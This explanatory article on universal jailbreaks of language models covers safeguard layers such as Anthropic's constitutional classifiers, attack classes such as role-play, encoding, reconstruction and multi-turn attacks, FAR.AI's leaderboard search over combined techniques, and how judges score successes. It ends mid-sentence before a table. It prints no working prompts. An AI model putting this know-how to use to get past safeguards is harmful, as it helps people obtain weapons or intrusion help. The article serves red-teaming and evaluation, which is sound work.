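# Universal jailbreaks and how many attack classes a safeguard must block to count as robust

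## What safeguards, jailbreaks and universal jailbreaks are

A universal jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards on most harmful requests in at least one area of misuse, with little or no change between requests. The term comes from the security testing of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models can answer questions in almost any field, and in a few, including biology, chemistry and computer intrusion, a good answer could help someone do serious harm. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are technical layers meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. They also commission red-teaming, which means authorised attempts to break those layers and find their weaknesses.

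When developers or outside testers call a safeguard robust, they usually base the claim on how many attacks were tried, how many succeeded, and how many known types were blocked. What they count depends on their definitions, which differ among the main testers.

### The layers of a deployed safeguard

The innermost layer is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline malicious requests. Filters and monitors form the outer layers. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists refusal training and the monitoring of conversations as the most common safeguards. It also mentions measures that target the attacker, such as detecting and banning malicious users. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), sorts defences by the stage at which they act. Pre-filters screen the user's input. System-prompt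 defences add safety instructions to the text that a developer places before every conversation. Fine-tuning changes the model through further training. Intra-process defences steer or interrupt the model while it generates text, and post-filters check the answer before it reaches the user.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, combined such layers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). It put two filters around a model that already had refusal training. Each filter was a language model fine-tuned to tell harmful text from harmless text. The input classifier scored the user's prompt. The output classifier scored the answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and cut the answer off once the score passed a threshold. It could not take back what the user had already seen, and in an automated test it stopped the answer too late on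 1.17% of jailbreak attempts. Both filters learned from synthetic examples that followed a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden content in a given field such as chemical weapons, so safeguards built this way can be strong in one field and nearly absent in another.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported two classes of attack that got past this arrangement. Reconstruction attacks scatter a harmful request through harmless material. Output obfuscation attacks produce answers that can look harmless when read without the question. Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the prompt. It used about 50% more compute than the pair it replaced, so the team added a smaller classifier to screen all traffic first and pass on only the suspicious part, roughly a tenth. In the final version,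 the first screen is a linear probe, a very small classifier that reuses the model's own internal computations. Cunningham and colleagues report that this version uses less than a fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier alone and flags 0.05% of ordinary traffic, against 0.38% for the 2025 system. Compute use and false alarms limit what a developer can deploy, because the classifiers run on ordinary customers' conversations and a false alarm turns away a legitimate user.

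In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a test of flagship models by the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) recommend adding another layer that monitors the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This reasoning can show signs that the model is complying with a harmful request even when the visible answer is encoded or translated.

All of this applies only when the developer hosts the model. The UK AI Security Institute points out that if anyone can download the weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model), a user can disable the filters and cheaply remove the refusal training.

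### What a jailbreak does to the layers

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. In Xu and colleagues' formal definition, an attacker starts from a harmful request *P* that the model *M* would normally refuse, and applies a transformation *T* to obtain a jailbreak prompt, *T*(*P*). A judge, human or automated, then decides whether the model's response, *M*(*T*(*P*)), fulfils *P*. The judge ignores *T*(*P*) because it may look nothing like the original request.

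For a layered system, *M* stands for the whole stack. The transformed prompt has to look harmless to the input filter, the model has to understand it and comply, and the answer has to pass the output filter and still be useful. These requirements conflict. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two heavily disguised attacks to Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one disguise and to 49% under the other. Defenders should probably not count on this drop in accuracy, because Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which it disappears as models grow more capable.

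Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests on which an attack obtains a harmful answer. To measure it, a tester holds *T* fixed across a set of requests and reports the fraction for which the judge accepts the response. Researchers also use the phrase for the share of successful attempts in a mixed pool of attacks, which can be very different. If 999 of 1,000 attacks always fail and one always works, the pooled rate is 0.1%, even though the one that works is a universal jailbreak.

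Pooled success rates also depend on how the attacks were chosen. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from their human red-teaming against successive versions of the system. The model without any safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them. Refusal training lowered the rate to about 14%, an input classifier to 2%, and the two classifiers together to 0.5%. A model with no safeguards should answer nearly everything, so the 16% is probably low because participants had reworded the questions so heavily to get past the filters that the answers no longer contained what the original questions asked for. In a separate test, the same team assembled attacks automatically and discarded any that failed against an unguarded model. Of the remaining attacks, 86% beat refusal training alone, and the classifiers brought that below 5%. The grading rules differed somewhat between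 the two tests, but the choice of attacks plausibly explains most of the gap between 14% and 86% for refusal-trained versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Xu and colleagues also object to relying on this one number because it doesn't show whether an attack works again on a second run or carries over to another model.

### Attack classes, primitives and variants

Attacks can be counted by class, primitive or variant. An attack class is a group of jailbreaks that work by the same mechanism, such as role-play or encoding. A primitive, as Timm and colleagues use the term, is one basic technique that an attacker uses to build a jailbreak. A variant is one combination of primitives, with all settings and wording fixed, that a tester runs and scores. Changing only a setting, such as the file format in which a primitive presents its text, produces a new variant of the same primitives.

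The number of attacks a safeguard must block varies by many orders of magnitude depending on the unit counted. FAR.AI's collection has 67 primitives, which combine into more than 100 million valid variants. Xu and colleagues group the whole literature into seven classes: attacks guided by a model's exposed scores or gradients, small reorderings of text, prompts written by another language model, attacks spread over several turns, attacks on a particular model's blind spots, human persuasion strategies, and mutated templates.

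Some classes in this scheme describe how an attacker finds a prompt, and others describe what the prompt does to the model. A filter processes only the finished prompt, and attacks from different classes may produce similar prompts while attacks from the same class produce quite different ones. Xu and colleagues classify an attack that combines mechanisms by its dominant one, although the attack may succeed because of a technique that the label leaves out. A claim such as "this safeguard blocks six of seven classes" therefore depends on how someone classified the attacks as well as on the safeguard.

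### The senses of "universal"

In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the word "universal" for a single faint pattern of pixel changes that made an image classifier mislabel almost any picture to which they added it. Wallace and colleagues extended the idea to text in 2019 with "triggers", short phrases that had a comparable effect on language models when placed next to any passage from a data set. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used the word for suffixes, strings added to the end of a request, that led chatbots to comply with many different harmful requests and also worked on models other than the ones used to develop them. In each case, one fixed pattern or string worked on many inputs. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, keeps this sense when it contrasts reusable, "query-agnostic" attacks with attacks made for a single request.

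Testers of deployed safeguards now use "universal" in several senses, but mainly to mean that a jailbreak works across a broad range of requests in one area. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach, possibly automated, that reliably bypasses safeguards on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain" and draws out highly detailed harmful information. The approach stays the same, but the exact wording may change between requests, so this definition is looser than the older idea of a single reusable string. Cunningham and colleagues restated the definition a year later with "a majority", which, read literally, is a much lower bar because six queries out of ten would meet it.

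Working across several areas is a stronger property than working within one. Timm and colleagues tested five areas (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber) and found that universal jailbreaks from random combination tended to work in only one, while those built by an experienced red-teamer more often covered three or more. Developers have spread their efforts unevenly, so it is hard to predict from success in one area whether a jailbreak will work in many. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of the UK AI Security Institute, said that his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful requests. An attack that works on those other requests may not work at all on biological misuse.

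The 2023 suffixes were also universal across models in a limited way, but current definitions mostly leave this sense out. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, describes attacks that work across a range of malicious requests "for a given model". Each developer now runs its own filters, so there is less reason to expect a jailbreak to work unchanged on another developer's model. Individual techniques do transfer to some extent. On the two current models that Timm and colleagues broke, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, some techniques raised the success rate in every area, and others helped or hurt depending on the model and the area. No combination of techniques from the same pool was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

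Finally, a jailbreak can be universal across the steps of a long task. Davies describes universal jailbreaks as ones that let users "carry out harmful processes that require many model interactions", and contrasts them with getting a model to say something toxic once. A list of separate questions tests this only indirectly, because in a real project later questions depend on earlier answers, and a mistake at one step can spoil the next. The conversation also grows, which gives a filter that checks its history more evidence at every turn.

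### Three working definitions

Testers have to turn these definitions into rules before they can score anything. The table compares three of these rules. Anthropic's comes from its bounty programme, which paid outside participants for jailbreaks and used questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| | Anthropic's bounty rule (Sharma and colleagues) | UK AI Security Institute (Davies) | FAR.AI (Timm and colleagues) |
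|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a jailbreak universal | Detailed answers to all ten questions on a fixed list | Consistent, accurate help through a harmful process of many interactions | Success on at least 75% of requests in at least one area |
| Requests | Ten weapons questions | Malicious requests in one category, such as biological misuse; details undisclosed | 72 requests in each of five areas |
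| Standard for a single answer | At least half the score of an unguarded model's average answer | Accuracy close to that of a similar model without safeguards | A pass from three automated graders, for compliance, relevance and harmful content |
| Sense of "universal" | Across requests in one area | Across the steps of a long task | Across requests in one area |

These rules can classify the same attack differently. Suppose a jailbreak works on any given request with a probability of exactly 75%. FAR.AI's rule would count a jailbreak with that success rate as universal if the threshold is "at least" 75%. In a single pass through Anthropic's ten questions, the same jailbreak would get answers to all of them only about 6% of the time (0.75 to the tenth power). It would need to work on about 93% of requests to have an even chance. Timm and colleagues write "at least" 75% in one passage and "greater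 than" in another, but with 72 requests the difference affects only a jailbreak that succeeds on exactly 54.

In later work from Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues use an intermediate category, the high-risk vulnerability, for attacks that get answers to at least six of eight questions. This 75% threshold is very close to FAR.AI's. Anthropic's testers found 13 such attacks against the older pair of classifiers, and four of them got answers to all eight questions, so the number of universal jailbreaks is either four or 13, depending on the definition.

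The UK AI Security Institute's rule is the hardest to compare, because it sets the threshold at a high rate of compliance with harmful requests without giving a number, and the institute keeps its high-risk tasks confidential. The rule is arguably also the closest to what worries governments. Testers can instead grade jailbreaks by severity, without a single pass mark. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has released a first framework for grading attacks on cybersecurity safeguards this way.

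### Why breadth matters

Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because of what an attacker without expert training needs. Such a person cannot check technical answers and so depends on getting reliable ones. A complex process raises many distinct questions, so a jailbreak that works for only one leaves most of the project undone. The model has to help with nearly all the questions and give specific details, not just general knowledge.

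Suppose a harmful project needs 20 answers, and a jailbreak gets each answer with probability *p* per try. If the attacker can try each question up to *k* times, and all tries are independent, the chance of getting all 20 answers is (1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)<sup>20</sup>. If *p* is 75% and the attacker has one try per question, this chance is 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or 0.3%. With three tries per question, all three fail only 1.6% of the time, and the chance of getting all 20 answers rises to 73%.

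| Success rate per try | One try per question | Two tries | Three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 0.3% | 7% |
| 75% | 0.3% | 28% | 73% |
| 90% | 12% | 82% | 98% |

A jailbreak exactly at FAR.AI's threshold is thus nearly useless for this project if the attacker gets one attempt per question, but more likely than not to be enough if the attacker gets three. How dangerous a jailbreak is depends on how many attempts the system allows as well as on the jailbreak's success rate.

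Sharma and colleagues have made a similar calculation, modeling a scientific process as a chain of steps that must all succeed. In their model, a step succeeds 95% of the time if the attacker has an answer as detailed as an unguarded model's, and 50% of the time if the answer has half the detail. Based on their most successful bounty participant, they assume that an attacker facing the classifiers gets the full answer 60% of the time and the partial one otherwise, so each step has a 77% chance of success. They estimate that over 50 steps the classifiers reduce the attacker's chance of completing the process by about five orders of magnitude. Over 20 steps, the same assumptions give the attacker a 0.5% chance with the classifiers and 36% without them.

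They call the model illustrative and list its faults, one of which is that real novices can recover from some errors by asking again. If the attacker could repeat each failed step once, the 0.5% would become 34%, almost what the unguarded attacker achieves without repeats. The unguarded attacker would reach 95% with the same allowance, so the classifiers would still help, but by a factor of about three instead of about 70.

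Independence is the most doubtful assumption in all of these figures, partly because questions differ in difficulty. In Anthropic's bounty programme, only four reports obtained a sufficiently detailed answer to the most resistant question, while over 30 did so for the easiest. The UK AI Security Institute also found that safeguards covered a single category of misuse unevenly, and that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. In an extreme case, a jailbreak might always work on 54 of FAR.AI's 72 requests in an area and never on the other 18. Its success rate would still be 75%, but a project with 20 questions drawn at random from the 72 would avoid all the blocked ones only about 0.1% of the time, and retrying would not help. The attacker would need another jailbreak for the blocked questions, which may well include the ones that matter most.

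Repeated tries at the same question are not independent either. A language model picks its words with some randomness, so a request that it refuses once may succeed on a second attempt. But an input classifier gives the same text the same score, so an attacker it has blocked must change the prompt to get past it. Retries also give the developer evidence of an attack. In the example with three tries per question, the attacker fails between six and seven times on average, and a developer that looks for such patterns can close the account before the project is finished.

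The calculation also assumes that the attacker can recognise a failed try. A refusal is easy to recognise, but a fluent wrong answer is not, especially for the novice Sharma and colleagues have in mind. If one in ten answers is wrong in a way the attacker cannot detect, the chance of 20 correct answers falls from 73% to about 9%. Anthropic's bounty participants had help that a real attacker would lack, because for most of the programme the organisers told them which answers had met the standard and then allowed one more submission.

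Other departures from independence favour the attacker. Multi-turn attacks work by building up context, as Xu and colleagues describe, so one success may make the next more likely. An attacker can also switch jailbreaks between the 20 questions. Sharma and colleagues allowed for this by pooling all of each participant's reports and counting how many of the ten questions the pooled reports answered.

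## Searching for universal jailbreaks by combining known techniques

Attackers rarely have to invent a technique, because many are already public. A tester can therefore search for universal jailbreaks by running many combinations of known techniques against a model and counting those that work across a whole area of misuse. FAR.AI did this in July 2026, when Timm and colleagues ran the same 1,500 attacks against the flagship models of four developers: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. In its launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI says that developers had usually compared each new model with its predecessor, which can show progress but not how safeguards compare across companies.

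### The building blocks

FAR.AI sorts its 67 primitives by their role in an attack. The 23 core strategies carry the harmful request, and each can serve as an attack by itself. Some wrap the request in a story or a role-play, and others present it as a document or a piece of code to complete. The 21 augmentations are text without the request, meant to make the model more willing to answer it, for instance by giving the model a persona or claiming authority. The 17 transforms encode the text or turn it into an image, so that filters may no longer detect it and refusal training may no longer be effective. The six follow-ups are fixed messages the tester sends after the model's first reply, usually to ask for more detail.

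Most of the primitives came from research papers, code repositories and online communities, and FAR.AI developed a few itself. The team usually wrote new prompts that used the mechanism of a published attack, because it expected developers to have patched the exact wording of popular prompts. Blocking only a list of known prompts would therefore have given a developer little protection in this test.

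Each variant consists of one core strategy, any number of augmentations, at most one transform and at most one follow-up. FAR.AI allowed only one transform because models often cannot read text that has gone through several. If every combination were valid, there would be 23 × 2<sup>21</sup> × 18 × 7, or about six billion. The 18 and 7 include the options of using no transform and no follow-up. Some primitives don't fit together, and Timm and colleagues estimate that hundreds of millions of combinations are valid.

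This number comes mostly from the augmentations. Each of the 21 can be present or absent, which gives about 2.1 million combinations for every core strategy, even without transforms or follow-ups. One more augmentation could roughly double the pool while giving an attacker only one new idea. So if a model withstood attacks "from a space of 100 million", we learn little about how many different mechanisms its safeguards can handle. The 67 primitives, or the 23 core strategies, are a better guide.

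### The harmful requests

The test set contains 360 requests, 72 in each of the five areas. Half ask for specific technical information that has little or no legitimate use in the form requested, without mentioning any intent to cause harm. The other half are less technical but openly malicious. A variant that succeeded on all 36 requests of one kind in an area would still need 18 of the other 36 to reach the threshold of 54. A technique that only hides bad intentions, or only draws out technical detail, is therefore unlikely to count as universal.

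Language models wrote most of the requests. For the technical half, FAR.AI had two outside specialists rate each request for scientific soundness, for harm beyond ordinary dual use, and for whether someone could make it sound harmless while still requesting the same thing. The specialists agreed less often on chemistry and explosives, where many procedures also have industrial or educational uses. They did not review the openly malicious half.

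Timm and colleagues also submitted each request ten times without a jailbreak, and counted it as answered if any of the ten answers met the standard for harmful help. Claude Fable 5 answered none of the 360 requests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15, seven of which were about radiological and nuclear matters. When asked to classify the requests, the four models labelled as harmful or blocked all but one of 1,440 (360 per model). A variant that reaches 75% has therefore changed the model's behaviour a great deal, and its success does not come from requests that the model classified as harmless.

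### Two ways of choosing what to run

FAR.AI could run only a tiny part of the pool, so it drew two samples. For the random sample of 1,000 variants, a program divided the variants evenly among the 23 core strategies and picked the other primitives at random. For the expert sample, a single experienced red-teamer specified 500 variants by hand. The red-teamer also had to cover each core strategy equally, with about 22 variants each, but could choose which augmentations, transforms and follow-ups to add. They chose primitives with a good track record and left out those likely to perform poorly.

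The random sample covers fewer than one in 100,000 of the valid combinations, but the precision of the estimate depends much more on the size of the sample than on the share of the population it covers. A thousand random draws are enough to estimate what proportion of the pool works against a model, unless that proportion is very small, but they are a poor way to find a rare combination that works exceptionally well.

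The expert's choices can't be used for that kind of estimate because they don't represent the pool. They are closer to what a skilled attacker would try first. But "expert-guided" in this test means that the red-teamer chose the attacks in advance from past experience, did not tailor them to any one model or area, and could not revise them after seeing how the targets responded.

### The three-stage funnel

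Running 1,500 variants on 360 requests against four models would take 2.16 million attempts, not counting follow-ups. Most variants fail nearly everywhere, and a handful of requests is enough to show this. FAR.AI therefore tested in three stages and treated each combination of variant, model and area separately.

The first stage tested every variant on eight requests per area, four technical and four openly malicious. A variant advanced for a given model and area if it succeeded on at least four of the eight. This stage took 240,000 attempts, a ninth of the number needed to test every variant on all 72 requests per area. The second stage used 24 new requests in the same area, and variants had to succeed on at least 12. Those that did were tested on the full set of 72 and counted as universal if they succeeded on at least 54.

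The first two thresholds are lower than the final 75% because small samples are noisy. The table shows the chance that a variant passes each stage, taken separately, assuming it works on each request independently and with the same probability.

| Variant's real success rate | At least 4 of 8 | At least 12 of 24 | At least 54 of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11% | 0.7% | practically 0% |
| 50% | 64% | 58% | 0.001% |
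| 75% | 97% | 99.8% | 56% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A variant with a true success rate of 75% thus passes the first screen about 97% of the time. If FAR.AI had required six of eight at this stage, it would have lost about a third of such variants. The lower bar lets many mediocre variants through, but the later stages remove them. Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5. Even if all of them had been borderline cases, FAR.AI would probably have lost only about two more at the first screen.

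The calculation is less reassuring for variants whose success varies widely between requests. FAR.AI divides the technical requests in each area into six subareas, and four requests cannot cover all six, so a variant could fail on the subareas in the screen and do well on the rest. All 1,500 variants also faced the same eight requests. If those eight happened to be better guarded than the other 64, the screen would have understated every variant's success. The automated judge also misses some real successes, which further understates how well the variants work.

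Chance can make a variant near the final threshold pass or fail. A variant with a real success rate of exactly 75% fails the last stage almost half the time. But FAR.AI counts a variant if it passes in any one of the five areas. A variant with a real success rate of 70% in every area would have about a 20% chance of passing all three stages in each, and about a two-in-three chance of passing in at least one. The counts could therefore shift if FAR.AI repeated the test with new requests, though the difference between 70% and 75% hardly matters to an attacker.

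### What the searches found

Neither search found a universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in any area, but both found many against the other two models. The percentages in the table are hit rates, the share of variants tried that were universal in at least one area.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search, 1,000 variants | 63 (6.3%) | 18 (1.8%) | 0 | 0 |
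| Expert choice, 500 variants | 385 (77%) | 231 (46%) | 0 | 0 |

The expert had half as many tries as random search, so hit rates are easier to interpret than counts. Timm and colleagues say that the expert found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random search. By count, the ratio is about six for Grok 4.5 and 13 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Per variant, the expert succeeded about 12 times as often on Grok 4.5 and 26 times as often on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

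The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) adds the results of the two searches together and reports 448 distinct universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These totals mean little by themselves because they depend mainly on how long the tester kept testing. Another 1,000 random variants would have added about 63 to the total for Grok 4.5. If the random sample is representative, more than six million of the valid combinations would count as universal jailbreaks against that model, though many would be near-duplicates.

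Of the two weaker models, Grok 4.5 had a higher hit rate from random search than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated with the Wilson method that FAR.AI uses, are 5.0% to 8.0% for Grok 4.5 and 1.1% to 2.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The expert results also put a lower bound on how many mechanisms worked. Since each core strategy had about 22 of the 500 variants, the 385 successes on Grok 4.5 must have come from at least 18 of the 23 core strategies, and the 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro from at least 11. When a skilled person chose what to combine with each strategy, the weakness was therefore broad, and neither developer could have removed it by blocking one or two techniques. The 63 random successes on Grok 4.5 don't support the same conclusion, because two core strategies could account for all of them.

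FAR.AI also tested earlier models from three of the developers. It found no universal jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, which suggests that the results for their successors were not luck. Ten of the expert's variants were universal in biology on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. But in the other four areas, Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more so.

### Where the safeguards held

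On the two weaker models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, random search found universal jailbreaks in every area except biology. A likely reason is how often the developer's system rejected requests before the model had produced any text, which Timm and colleagues recorded in the test without jailbreaks. The table shows the share of requests rejected this way for the technical half of the requests.

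| Model | Biology | Cyber | Chemistry | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 80.6% | 0% | 38.9% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.2% | 0% | 2.8% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.6% | 80.6% | 2.8% | 19.9% | 5.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Biology is the only area in which all four developers stopped most requests at this outer layer. In explosives and cyber, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI stopped none of the technical requests at that layer and, on the input side, relied on the model itself to refuse. The variants repeatedly overcame that refusal. This fits FAR.AI's advice to place independent filters around a model, although five areas and two models are too few to show that the filters made the difference.

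GPT-5.6 Sol complicates the explanation, because its outer layer let most chemical and explosives requests through, yet no variant was universal in those areas either. Refusal training that is harder to overcome, or monitors that act later, could account for this. The test doesn't show which, because Timm and colleagues scored only the final result of the whole system. Claude Fable 5's outer layer rejected every unmodified request, so the test without jailbreaks doesn't show how the model behind it would have responded.

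### What the expert's judgement added

Because chance decided which optional primitives went into each variant in the random sample, Timm and colleagues could compare the average success rates of variants with and without a given primitive. They call the difference the primitive's marginal lift. The five primitives that the expert used far more often than the random search all had a positive lift, and five that the expert left out had a negligible or negative one. Experience had evidently led the red-teamer to choose techniques that help and avoid those that get in the way. But the lift is an average over many combinations, so it can hide techniques that work only in pairs.

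The two searches gave similar results for where the safeguards were weakest. Timm and colleagues compared the average success rates from the random and expert samples for the two vulnerable models in each of the five areas, which gives ten pairs of model and area. Spearman's rank correlation between the two sets of rates was 0.93. This measure is 1 if the pairs are in the same order under both searches, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

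FAR.AI concludes that experts exploit the same weak points as automated search more effectively, rather than uncovering different ones. If so, a developer could use cheap automated search to find where its safeguards are weak before hiring experienced attackers. The evidence supports this for the toolkit that FAR.AI used. But the expert worked with the same 67 primitives and had to spread the variants over the same 23 core strategies, which left little room to find a new kind of weakness. The correlation is also between results by area, not by technique, so two searches could both find that a model is weak on cyber requests and strong on biology while getting through its safeguards in quite different ways.

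Anyone with the toolkit could repeat the random search and expect a similar hit rate, but that rate is an imperfect measure of robustness because it depends on what else is in the pool. If FAR.AI added 20 useless augmentations, the rate might well fall even though the safeguards had not changed. The expert's hit rate is less sensitive to such additions because an expert ignores them, but it depends on one person's judgement, and another red-teamer might have scored higher or lower.

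### Limits of the design

The largest omission is adaptive attacks. FAR.AI used only static attacks, and even its follow-up messages were fixed, regardless of the model's replies. Timm and colleagues left out methods that repeatedly query a target and revise the attack because running them for so many variants and requests would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. The omission therefore matters most for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the models with the best results. FAR.AI also deliberately held some attacks back, according to its launch post.

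A ranking of models based on static attacks may change when attackers can adapt. Cisco, a networking company, tested 15 commercial models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker adapted over several turns, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). In conversation, the success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% to 73%, and the rates against the Claude models rose from low single digits to between 11% and 16%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which had done relatively badly against single prompts, had the lowest rate in conversation, at about 8%. Cisco tested older models than FAR.AI did and reported pooled success rates rather than universal jailbreaks, so its figures do not contradict FAR.AI's ranking, but they suggest that the ranking might not hold against adaptive attackers.

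FAR.AI also tested the models only in plain chat. Many customers now use them as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps and work with files, websites and other software. The test provides no evidence about attacks that could reach an agent through these sources, or about harmful help that might be spread over actions that each look ordinary.

The reasoning level, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers, also differed between models. Timm and colleagues ran Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at high from the start. They ran the first stage for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium, because pilot tests had shown these two to be robust, and planned to retest at high any variant that passed. They argue that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the lower setting should have helped the attacks. Cisco's test offers some support, since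 turning on reasoning roughly halved the 88% success rate of adaptive conversations against Grok 4.1 Fast.

If that pattern is general, the zeros for the two strongest models are somewhat more impressive than they look, and the counts for the other two would have been higher at lower settings. Heavily encoded requests could be an exception, because a model may need a lot of reasoning to decode them. The funnel would have discarded any such variant that failed at medium, even if it could have succeeded at high.

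The test conditions differed slightly between the four models, although FAR.AI describes them as identical. Apart from the reasoning level, FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro two weeks before the others and with a shorter limit on answer length. Timm and colleagues found that this limit might have cut off fewer than 0.1% of answers, so it can hardly explain the gaps between the models.

The results also do not show how often the safeguards refused legitimate users. All 360 requests were harmful, so a system that refused everything would have scored perfectly. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that accounts for this by combining a test of common adversarial techniques with measurements of how well models answer harmless requests. Without such measurements, we cannot tell how much of the advantage of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol comes from better distinguishing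 harmful requests from harmless ones, and how much from refusing more requests of both kinds.

Finally, a count gives every universal jailbreak the same weight, whatever an attacker could do with it. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes the Frontier Model Forum's draft framework for cyber jailbreaks, which scores each from zero to three on four properties: the capability an attacker gains, the range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to deploy, and how easy it is to discover. Capability gain matters most, and a jailbreak that provides nothing beyond existing tools scores zero on it. FAR.AI's method provides good evidence about ease of discovery and some about range, but much less about capability gain, because Timm and colleagues did not directly assess whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker.

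### How the results have aged

Timm and colleagues intended to update the leaderboard with each major model release, but in November 2026 FAR.AI's launch post still gave the July results. All four developers had released newer models by then. FAR.AI had also sent the developers an unredacted version of the report before publication so they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. Some of the weaknesses FAR.AI found may no longer exist.

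Other rankings suggest that the July order was sound at the time but may not have lasted. F5's *AI Insights August 2026* (2026), from a company that sells security products, placed Claude Fable 5 at the top of its security index and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. A later edition, F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, placed Grok 4.7 third, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Grok 4.7 might not pass FAR.AI's test, because F5 uses different attacks and a different scoring method, but its ranking is a reason not to apply the result for Grok 4.5 to its successors.

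The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a security company that organises public red-teaming competitions, covers still newer models. In November 2026, it put the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds at 5.7% for chemical and 6.2% for biological misuse on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, and at 1.4% for chemical misuse on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* adds that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. Like Cisco's figures, the tracker's are pooled rates and can't be converted into a number of universal jailbreaks.

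## Deciding what counts as a success and as a separate attack

A count of universal jailbreaks depends on two decisions. A judge decides whether each answer counts as harmful help, and the tester decides whether two successful variants are separate attacks or versions of the same one. Either decision can change the count greatly even if the safeguard stays the same.

### From an answer to a success

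The judge in Xu and colleagues' formal definition returns only "true" or "false". Real answers range from flat refusals to complete instructions, so someone has to set a threshold for success. Timm and colleagues use a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, to give every answer three scores between 0 and 1. The compliance score measures how helpfully the answer fulfils the harmful request. The relevance score measures whether it addresses what the attacker wanted, since a jailbreak can lead a model to answer a different question. The rubric is a list of harmful details, and the third score is the share of them that the answer contains. An answer counts as a success only if it scores at least 0.75 on both compliance and relevance and at least 0.5 on the rubric.

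To build the rubric for each request, FAR.AI collected ten answers from a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, discarded those that did not comply, and extracted the key information from the rest. The judge ignores the harmless items, so an answer that gives only general background should not pass. The rubric threshold is lower than the other two because the rubrics are deliberately broad and a dangerous answer need not include every item. But the judge might reject an answer that is dangerous in a way that none of DeepSeek's answers were.

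### How often the judge is wrong

To check the judge, five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 jailbreak attempts. They looked for specific, usable guidance towards the attacker's goal, and ignored whether the answer began with a refusal or a promise to help. A second person also labelled a fifth of the sample. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.80.

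Reviewers then rechecked the 84 answers where the judge and the first labeller disagreed, without seeing either verdict, and reversed 18 of the human labels. They did not recheck the answers where the two agreed, so this step could only lower the measured error rates.

After the review, the judge had wrongly accepted 8 of 354 failed attempts, a false-positive rate of 2.3%. It had missed 58 of 246 real jailbreaks, a false-negative rate of 23.6%. In biology it had missed 20 of 60, or 33%.

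A judge that misses this many successes makes FAR.AI's 75% bar much harder to reach than it looks. Suppose a jailbreak works on a share *t* of requests, and the judge misses a share *m* of the successes and wrongly accepts a share *f* of the failures. The expected score is *t*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *t*)*f*. Timm and colleagues do not make this calculation, but their overall error rates imply that a jailbreak that works on 95% of requests would score about 73%. It would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75% on average. In biology, even a jailbreak that always works would score about 67%.

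The last two columns of the table apply the same formula to the error rates that FAR.AI measured in each area.

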